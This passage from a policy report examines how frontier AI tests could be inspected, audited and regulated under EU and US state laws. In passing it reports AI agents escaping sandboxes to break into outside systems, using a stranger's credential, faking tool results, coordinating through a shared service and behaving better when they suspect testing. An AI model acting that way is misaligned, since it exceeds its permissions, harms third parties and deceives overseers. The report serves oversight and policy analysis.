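Intent is hard to prove and the measurable losses are small, which may explain why no victim has sued. The companies also have reasons to settle quietly, since they depend on one another's services. A victim could still sue, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows two years to bring a claim.

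## Checking that a test was run safely

Incident reports and lawsuits come after a test has gone wrong. To check a test that seems to have gone well, someone outside the team that ran it has to see records that developers rarely publish. An inspector would want seven kinds of records, and no regulator or auditor currently has the right to see all of them for an unreleased model.

### The records an inspector would need

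The inspector would first check that the developer can identify the exact version of the model under test and say whether it was built from a model already on sale. The developer should also list the tools, instructions and safeguards that the model ran with. "Safeguards off" is too vague, because a developer can remove refusals, filters and product instructions separately. OpenAI's later experiments with ExploitGym suggest that the company's product software and instructions strongly affect how agents behave. An inspector should therefore ask why the developer removed each protection and who approved its removal.

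The inspector would next check the network boundary. A diagram should show every route out of the test environment, including services shared with other work. The inspector would also want the results of a check, done before the run began, in which people tried to get out. A diagram alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents got out through a package service they were supposed to use. At Irregular, trying to load an outside website from a test machine would probably have revealed the open connection.

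Permissions determine what an agent can do within the boundary and through any opening in it. The inspector would ask which accounts and credentials the agent had, and whether it could install software or contact people. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools but had no need to message strangers. A written list of permitted actions also shows, after an incident, whether the model exceeded its instructions or did what the testers allowed.

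The inspector needs to know who receives a monitoring alarm and what that person must do about it. OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the run continue. The stop procedure should therefore name someone who can end a run without permission from the team that wants the results. It should also list the events that require a stop and the conditions for restarting.

The logs should come from machines that the agent cannot alter. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool results, so a transcript is not reliable evidence of what happened. If a contractor hosts the test, the developer also needs its own copy of the logs, because Anthropic found the break-ins at Irregular's test environment by searching its own records.

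The last record is the review after the test, which should show how many runs the reviewers covered and what they looked for. Reading a sample is not enough when incidents are rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

### What outsiders can obtain now

| Record | Closest existing route | Main weakness |
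|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards removed | Model Report under the EU Code of Practice | Depends on the model being on the EU market |
| Network boundary and permissions | Request from the EU AI Office; Illinois auditor from 2028 | The Office is limited to marketed models, and the auditor depends on what the developer's framework covers |
| Monitoring | State safety frameworks, which must cover models that get around oversight in internal use | The state receives a policy and summaries |
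| Stop procedure | State frameworks, which must cover the response to critical safety incidents | Most escapes do not count as critical safety incidents |
| Logs | Request from the EU AI Office | Limited to marketed models |
| Review afterwards | Incident report | Required only if the incident qualifies |

The EU AI Office is in the strongest position to check this, because it could in principle request all seven records for a test of a marketed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

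State requirements are much weaker. Illinois law requires developers to keep information redacted from published documents for five years, and to keep audit reports for longer. It does not require them to keep test logs, so a developer could delete the logs of a hacking test after a month without breaking that law, unless it had promised in its own framework to keep them.

### Knowing that a model exists

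An inspector also has to know that a test took place. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator normally has to establish that the law covers a company or model before it can demand information. For a model that never leaves the company, whether the law applies depends on the model's training computation, abilities and uses, which only the developer knows.

A model on sale is much easier to notice than an internal one, because users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. An internal model produces none of these signals, so a regulator may have strong powers to request records but no reason to use them.

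This problem is less serious for the largest companies, since any regulator knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. But the regulator may not know about a particular model, and New York's register of developers will not change that. Without the Hugging Face breach, outsiders might never have heard of OpenAI's research model.

When a developer does report on internal use, the state receives a summary. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York do not require the underlying evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs, and have no way to verify what developers tell them. Illinois also asks only for summaries. Even an honest developer can submit an inaccurate summary. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic could have reported in good faith that its hacking tests had no internet access, because it did not discover the April break-in until July.

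Kwon and Casper suggest also requiring the underlying data and methods, or continuous logs that regulators could inspect. Both would help, but California would need secure storage and more people who can interpret the material, since it has only one AI adviser.

Until that changes, employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations, as Kwon and Casper argue. California and Illinois require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising safety concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois employees can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

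These whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who configures a test network might not qualify, although the Illinois act preserves that person's rights under the state's general whistleblower law.

### Illinois audits the developer's own plan

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

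Law firms differ on what the audit in Illinois's act covers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on safety frameworks. The enrolled text supports DLA Piper's reading. That section covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section.

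The audit is therefore only as strict as the framework the developer wrote. If the framework does not mention test environments, an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose sandboxes were open to the internet.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the senior staff responsible for making employees and contractors follow the rules. This requirement gives the auditor the best basis for examining tests, because the auditor could ask how the developer supervises a firm like Irregular even if the framework is vague about that supervision.

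The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are understandable for documents that describe security weaknesses, though they would make it very hard to search a hundred thousand test runs unless the developer also provided computers and search tools there.

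If the auditor finds a material deviation, they must explain it in the report and may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The audit provisions do not require the developer to follow the recommendations. However, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer violates its own framework, so the report could prompt an investigation.

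Redaction may make such an investigation difficult. Developers can remove details to protect their cybersecurity, and details of a sandbox flaw could easily qualify. State officials can ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions", so they might learn that a developer broke its containment rules without learning how.

Auditors may also have little to examine in the first audits, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to be audited begin on the same day.

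### California regulates the auditors

Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Neither makes a developer undergo an audit.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. An organisation can charge the developer market rates, but its fee cannot depend on its findings, and the developer cannot control its conclusions. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

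*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that wants an assessment can choose an organisation and negotiate access. The organisation must report to the state each year on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to hand over its findings on a particular company.

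The main incentive for developers to commission an audit is legal. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by AI, a court can consider that the developer passed an audit under a recognised standard, although this does not settle the case. A victim's lawyer could also ask why a developer had never commissioned one.

The bill became narrower in the legislature. An analysis of an earlier version by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law. The signed version defines a covered audit only as an assessment of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. California law has no specific rule on sandboxes, so a covered audit might never examine a sandbox.

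AB 1405, the other bill, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody can sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors cannot seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. A bad auditor therefore faces clearer consequences under AB 1405 than a developer that contains a test badly.

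### Evaluators and auditors that companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded" third-party evaluators, who would work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. If these evaluators can see unreleased models, they could largely solve the problem Kwon and Casper describe, because they would know a model existed long before any regulator did.

How useful embedded evaluators are will depend on terms that a regulator would normally set. Evaluators would need to be able to see test logs without asking the team that ran the test, and to report a danger to someone outside the company. The company should not be able to dismiss them for reporting one. US banking regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank cannot replace them. An embedded evaluator who stays only as long as the company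 wishes has much less independence.

The newsletter AI Central argues that embedding evaluators would favour large companies, because developers that publish their models' weights have no central organisation to embed them in. This is overstated, since a company such as Meta trains and tests a model before publishing the weights. AI Central's complaint that the proposed remedies neglect sandboxes is stronger. An evaluator with the right expertise could examine the sandboxes, but the promise would have to include that work.

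The White House Accord adds a promise of an external auditor.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Redacted report to the state; penalty possible if the developer broke its framework |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | By agreement | No set consequence; a court may consider the audit |
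| California AB 1405, register by 2029 | Developer | By agreement | The state can act against the auditor for misconduct |
| Embedded evaluators | Company, unless it agrees otherwise | By agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Accord's external auditor | Company, unless it agrees otherwise | By agreement | Not enforceable in court |

In every row, the company being checked can choose who checks it. The rules on fees and conflicts of interest reduce the risk of a lenient verdict, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to go easy on the company. A state could assign auditors itself if it could find enough qualified ones.

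### Two trials of outside access

Outsiders have already done this kind of work at both companies. At Anthropic, a METR employee had three weeks and a narrow task, which was to attack the company's monitoring. An auditor reading a policy would miss the kind of weaknesses he found, because a monitoring system can match its description and still fail. But the exercise examined only one of the seven records, and it took place because Anthropic agreed to it.

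The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI was broader. The investigators could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, which is much more access than any state law guarantees an auditor. A summary written by OpenAI would probably have repeated the company's first explanation of the agents' motives, which the investigators disputed.

OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information. The investigators had little time on site and an interest in being invited back.

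An investigator with legal authority could avoid most of these limits by choosing the period, keeping copies of the evidence and staying until the work was finished. It would not have to worry about being invited back. These powers would still be of little use without people who can interpret the logs, and for now many of those people work for the developers or the few groups that developers invite.

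### Standards for test environments

Auditors need something to measure a test against, and no binding technical standard for containing an AI agent exists in the EU or the United States. Several existing standards cover part of the problem:

- ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company can use it to control access to its systems, but it does not specify how to contain an agent that is looking for a way out.
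- ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including risk assessment.
- ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the competence of testing laboratories, such as trained staff and reliable records. It could be adapted for evaluators like Irregular.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The three US state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but not to follow any particular one. But a developer that adopts ISO/IEC 27001 in its framework would have to comply with it.

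More specific guidance is at an earlier stage. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue is mandatory for many federal systems but not for private developers. The version for groups would be particularly relevant because in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate cooperated through a shared service.

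In 2025, the UK's AISI published a toolkit that classifies a sandbox by the tools the model has, the isolation of the host machine and the isolation of the network. It gives testers a common vocabulary for describing an environment, but they don't have to use it. Testers must also still decide how much isolation a test needs, and AISI itself chose to allow internet access in the test that went wrong.

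European standards bodies have been drafting standards to support the AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems rather than laboratory tests of general-purpose models. The EU Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art methods, so the expected precautions can change as models improve, but a provider and a regulator may disagree about what the state of the art was on the day of a test.

California may produce more useful standards. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how sandboxes fail in practice, but their employers will have an incentive to favor a standard they already meet. Irregular's promised white paper could also help, though outsiders would need to review an evaluator's advice on its own practices.

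An advantage of vague rules is that they become outdated more slowly. A standard that described a safe sandbox in detail in 2025 might have approved OpenAI's package service. Specifying checks would be safer than listing approved software. For example, a standard could require an attempt to break out of the sandbox before each series of tests, and require the run to stop if an alarm goes off.

### Safety cases before large training runs

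In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough in a particular setting. In other industries, companies often submit safety cases to a regulator. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began requiring operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases, which the regulator had to accept before the installations could operate.

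In a safety case for a hacking test, the main claim would be that no agent can affect a system outside the test. The developer would have to support this with the boundary diagram, the results of the attempted breakout, the monitoring plan and the stop procedure, so the safety case would contain most of the records that an inspector needs before the test begins. A developer that cannot show evidence of a boundary check in its safety case should not start the test, whereas an auditor may report the missing evidence only months later.

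The timing of the case matters because a case written before training has to predict what the model will be like, and a model's habits can change during training, as those of OpenAI's research model did. The attack on Hugging Face also took place during an evaluation, not a large training run. A rule based only on training runs could therefore miss such evaluations, unless it required the developer to update the case before any test with safeguards removed and after any escape.

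Who accepts the safety case matters just as much. The British military's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but one of the planes exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed a serious fire risk, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that writes and approves its own case could make the same mistake, especially close to a release date.

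An outside reviewer with the power to block a test would have been most useful at OpenAI in the two days before staff restarted the hacking tests in July. The reviewer could have asked for evidence that the agents no longer had a way out of the test environment.

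## Keeping rules in step with growing capability

OpenAI took two days to restart its hacking tests in July 2026, while legislators have taken one to five years to put a frontier AI law into effect. Models improve a great deal in that time. The legal dates are easy to establish, but measures of capability are much rougher.

### From bill to enforcement

The table counts from the introduction of each law to the last date on which one of its main duties or powers takes effect.

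| Law | Introduced | Adopted or signed | First duties on frontier developers | Last main step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026, the Commission's powers over models | 63 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 months |
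| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025, as a loan bill | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028, frameworks and audits | 35 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. After adoption, more than two years passed before the Commission could enforce those rules. The EU moved faster with the Digital Omnibus. It proposed the amendments in November 2025 and they were in force eight months later, but one of their main effects was to postpone duties on high-risk systems.

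The 35-month total for Illinois is misleading because it counts from the introduction of SB 315, which then made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. The AI rules were added later by amendment. Digital Policy Alert records that the state Senate passed the amended bill on 21 May 2026 and that the whole legislature had adopted it by 29 May. The first audits come 19 months after the Senate vote.

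California's total is misleading too. Senator Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53 only in July 2025, and they were in force within six months. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, a vetoed bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024. Counting from that bill, California took almost two years.

### How fast the models change

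Developers launch new models every few months. Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and had launched Mythos 5 by June. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and began rolling out its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Outsiders also see each model late. METR estimates that developers' internal models are about two months ahead of public ones. Similarly, Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The lead can be much longer, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before release.

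The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's "time horizon". METR gives people and agents the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful people took. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

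Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR research that Pistillo quotes. It has since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's revised figures from January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling roughly every three and a half months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds an acceleration on a broader index, where the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024.

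### What the two speeds imply together

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its first audits are due from 1 January 2028, just under 18 months later. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 22-fold in that time. If it doubles every seven months, it would grow about sixfold. The table applies the same arithmetic to other legal intervals.

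| Legal interval | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between summaries of internal-use assessments (all three states) | 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Between framework reviews, and between Illinois audits | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| From signing SB 315 to its first audits | 18 | 22-fold | 6-fold |
| Between renewals of registration in New York | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
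| From signing SB 53 to the earliest ordinary change in its computing threshold | 27 | 110-fold | 15-fold |

The last row assumes that California's legislature acts in 2027 on the first recommendations it receives, and that the change takes effect the following January, as most California laws do.

These figures assume that a past trend will continue unchanged, so they are not forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Small differences in the assumed rate also change the projected dates considerably. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, a model growing at the faster rate would reach tasks that take a person a working month around mid-2027, compared with spring 2028 at the slower rate. Pistillo quotes an estimate by METR's researchers, based on the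 seven-month trend, with an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

The measure itself is also reaching its limit. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures only public models and, because of limited capacity, may publish a result long after a release or skip the release. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 it had already put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A 22-fold increase from there would mean tasks of about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, a level METR could not confirm with its current tasks.

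The ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into greater danger either. Irregular thought most frontier models could have broken into the poorly protected site that its tests reached by mistake, so a model limited to much shorter tasks might have caused the same incident. But persistence does matter for containment, as the escape of OpenAI's long-running model showed. A regulator can reasonably use the growth figures to judge how soon to review a rule, but not to predict what the rule will have to deal with.

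### Computing thresholds

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25. Such thresholds are easy to write into law, and a developer usually knows before training whether a model will exceed them. But they measure training computation, and the capability developers get from a given amount of computation keeps rising.

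Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally favours SB 53's narrow scope but warns about this drift. It says algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, by January 2028 a developer could match a September 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using about a third of the compute. The new model would fall well below the threshold, while the law would still cover the older, less efficient one.

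The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more models will exceed 10^26, including some that are no longer among the most capable. A fixed number can therefore cover models that no longer need supervision while missing others that do.

Rules based on training computing are also hard to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model. SB 53 counts the computing used for both the original training and later fine-tuning, but Lawfare questions how this works when different companies did each. If both count, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for customer service. If only the company's own computing counts, firms such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build on an open-weight model and sell near-frontier capabilities without coming under the law. Lawfare recommends counting all the computing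 but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computing.

Developers can also use computing after training, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies of it together, as OpenAI did in its July test. None of the three state laws counts this computing, but the EU Code of Practice treats an increase in it as a reason to reassess a model.

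### Reviews at fixed dates

Illinois requires a yearly review of the safety framework and a yearly audit. This schedule suits a product released in numbered versions, but Kwon and Casper explain why it works badly for internal models. Customers want a stable version, while a company's own staff can retrain a model on the company's code, which makes it better at navigating the company's systems. They can also connect it to other models, or split one assessed model into several variants that develop separately. By the next yearly review, several models might have replaced the one the company assessed.

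No single day in the late stage of Claude Opus 4.6's training would have been the obvious one for a review. According to Anthropic's own description, which Pistillo quotes, the company gave its staff several snapshots for provisional use throughout that stage, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

Changes in the model can trigger reviews instead, but somebody must then decide which changes are large enough. Under the state laws, the developer mostly sets and applies the criteria. Its framework must describe the criteria for updating it and how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to require new disclosures. The EU Code names some possible reasons for an update, such as new tools, but leaves the same judgement to the provider.

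Even honest developers can miss the combined effect of many small changes, because neither the state laws nor the Code clearly requires them to compare the current model with the last assessed version.

### Tests that stop working

Developers need tests to show whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, but tests become less informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Differences that small could be random noise. Researchers then produced a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the test appeared in early 2025, and a later model, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%.

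When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can still show that a model is capable, but not how much more capable it is than the last one. A statute that named a particular test would have this problem within a few years. The state laws avoid it by letting developers choose their tests, so nobody outside the company has to approve a new one.

Harder replacement tests tend to need longer tasks, extra tools and realistic networks, which make an escape more damaging. Keeping a test informative may therefore make its environment harder to contain.

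Tests of behaviour are also less reliable because a model that suspects it is being tested, as Mythos Preview sometimes seemed to, may behave better than usual. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told WPXI in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If that is partly because they get better at recognising tests, behaviour scores will become less informative as regulators come to rely on them more. Records of a model's behaviour during ordinary internal use would give some protection, since that use is not a test.

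### The mechanisms for catching up

Legislators knew their definitions would become outdated. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, which the California Legislature quotes in its analysis of SB 53, Governor Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

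Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the aims, such as limiting "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. An August 2026 copy of the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed, so California has yet to use the mechanism.

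Illinois is slower to update its rules. The Illinois General Assembly fixed the 10^26 threshold in the statute and asked the emergency management agency to recommend updates from 1 January 2029, two and a half years after the governor signed the law. One section allows a quicker change by letting the agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state act. A developer that complies with the designated federal rule counts as complying with the state act. But the federal rule must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and no such rule exists.

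New York is the most flexible of the three because its office can write its own rules, mainly on reporting. The office has not yet been able to use that power because the act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states block it. It can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities justify it. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used either power.

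The Code of Practice shows that detailed rules can be written in less time than a statute. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024 and published it on 10 July 2025. The Code can also change without a new regulation, and its requirement to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as those methods improve. However, the Code is voluntary, so companies that dislike it can refuse to sign, as Meta did.

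The Code's triggers for reassessment are the closest existing answer to models that change every week, because a new tool or a large increase in computing can require a new evaluation at any time. Nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can tell whether a trigger has ever led to a reassessment, since Model Reports go to the Office and companies do not have to publish them in full. The triggers would also have had little effect on OpenAI's research model, which the company never placed on the EU market.

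### Whether speed excuses the gaps

The speed of change in AI, which lawmakers who want to wait often cite as a reason not to regulate, is a good argument against writing a particular benchmark or an approved list of sandbox software into a statute. It is a much weaker argument against duties to contain a test, take reasonable care and report when an agent gets out. A law could forbid developers to let an agent enter someone else's computer without permission, and the rule would apply equally to agents with time horizons of two hours and two hundred. Courts already do something similar in negligence law, where they apply the same general standard of care to technologies that did not exist when they developed that standard.

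The 2026 incidents support this view. An open internet connection, a shared package service and a monitoring alarm that did not stop the test all contributed, and a competent engineer could have understood each one without a theory of future AI. A reporting duty would be easier still, because it concerns events that have already happened.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the lag in regulation less on the technology than on a long habit of not legislating. They compare this to the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they patch software instead of rewriting it. They argue that the US government keeps applying laws written for other purposes, and that each patch makes the next problem harder to solve. Their examples are the export controls on Anthropic and the White House's reported pressure on OpenAI, which ended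 within weeks through informal negotiations. Officials can evidently act fast, but the legal scholars they cite call this kind of regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute.

But general duties don't entirely solve the problem of pace, because adequate containment depends on what the model can do. A sandbox that contained OpenAI's earlier models did not contain their successor, so a developer could have met a reasonable standard in January and fallen below it in July without changing its sandbox. The legal duty to contain models would have stayed the same, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the developer's containment was adequate.

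Regulators have few people who can make that judgement. California has a single AI adviser for the frontier law, and even METR, a specialist, cannot measure every public model. A court can take years and rely on expert witnesses, but an inspector trying to prevent an escape may have days. A vague duty enforced by an office without engineers could become little more than a paperwork requirement, and a company might spend more on lawyers to defend its sandbox than on improving it.

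Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and handle competition and data protection. This would address the shortage directly, but Congress would first have to pass a statute, and the agency would then need time to recruit. A quicker alternative might be an industry-funded self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in the summer of 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Such a body could hire from the companies and pay salaries that a state office cannot, but it would depend on the firms it supervised.

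The lack of staff is a better reason for caution than the speed of the technology, but it justifies delaying only some rules. Judging whether a sandbox is strong enough takes scarce expertise, and the answer changes with each model. Far less expertise is needed to check whether a developer tried to break out of its own sandbox before a test, whether someone had the authority to stop the run, or whether the company reported an escape on time. A small office could enforce those duties now and leave the harder judgements until it had hired people to make them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that California's early choices, including how it sorts incident reports, will shape its approach for years, so the office should decide early which reports an engineer must read.

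## Choosing a rule for the testing phase

Lawmakers have seven main ways to regulate the testing of frontier models. They can extend existing duties to tests, require developers to announce their riskiest tests, set standards for containment, require a permit, require reports of near misses, make developers pay for any harm, or let an official stop a test. What triggers a rule matters as much as what it requires, because a duty that begins when a model is released would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

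Some members of Congress from both parties think the present arrangement has failed. Ten House members wrote in September that the country cannot rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI set the goals and conditions of its test and chose to leave the safeguards off. Branch wants legally enforceable standards to replace company discretion.

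### Extending existing duties

The easiest rule to draft would apply developers' existing duties for released models to unreleased ones. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used inside a company should trigger the same safety and security requirements as a comparable model on the market. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, similarly wants safeguards to cover risky uses inside companies. OpenAI accepted part of the principle in August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models under training or evaluation.

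Such a law must still define when the duty begins. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The last condition would have covered OpenAI's July test. However, regulators would mostly have to believe what the company told them. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be harder to manipulate but would not track risk closely, because a long, harmless run could exceed the limit while a short, dangerous one stayed below it.

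Existing authorities could enforce the extended duties, so the public cost would be low. But a state that extended SB 53 to tests would also extend the law's main weakness. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company could evade the rule by promising very little.

Kwon and Casper therefore also consider stronger sanctions, including fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on releases until the company's internal practices comply. The ban would put pressure on a company about to launch a product, but not on a laboratory that sells nothing.

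### Notice before a high-risk test

A rule could also require developers to notify an authority before they run a dangerous test. August (2026) proposes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that developers register frontier models before deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety work, before their own staff start using the model, and share it with selected government agencies. Requiring notice of individual tests would go slightly further than these proposals.

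If the law required notice of tests with internet access, OpenAI and Irregular would not have filed anything, because both thought their environments were closed. The requirement should instead depend on what testers know beforehand, such as whether the agent's task is to attack computers and whether they have removed its safeguards. Even this rule would have missed the OpenAI agent that used a stranger's credential on 13 May, because it was not taking a hacking test.

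A useful notice would name the developer, the model, the host and the dates, describe how the testers had closed the network, and give a contact who can be reached at night. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July but did not know whose agents were responsible. With a list of current hacking tests, officials could have called the few companies running them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so notice might have saved up to four days, though Hugging Face had already cut off the agents.

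Companies will object that notices expose secrets, but a notice does not need to include model weights or test questions. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets and reasonably fear leaks, but point out that regulators of banking, nuclear power and medicines check sensitive information without publishing it. Stix and colleagues would give the public only a general description of internal safeguards, partly to avoid encouraging companies to race one another.

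A more serious objection is that the rule could deter safety testing. In the United States, developers choose whether to run most of these tests. If paperwork applies only to tests without safeguards, a company can avoid it by leaving the safeguards on and learning less about its model. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring the same notice for any agent with the same abilities and permissions, whether the company is testing it or using it to write code. They could also require dangerous-capability tests, as the EU Code of Practice does for its signatories' most capable models. Notice without a waiting period would take a developer perhaps an hour.

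A developer could still evade the duty by calling a test routine training. A higher penalty for escapes from unannounced tests would make this riskier for the developer.

### Containment standards by level of hazard

*Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, proposes matching safeguards to an agent's permissions. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, change infrastructure or spend money would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, strict logs, a reliable off switch and human approval for its most consequential actions. The article favours this approach because regulators can check whether a system can run code without first agreeing on whether it is "superintelligent".

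OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet in July, but they found a way to reach it. The hazard level therefore has to reflect the agent's skill as well as its permissions, and developers usually measure skill by testing. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tie their precautions to "tripwires", evaluation results that require stronger protection. This works for internal use, which can wait for the results, but a developer has to choose the containment for a hacking test before it has them. A standard could solve this by presuming that a new model is at least as skilled as the most capable model the developer has already tested.

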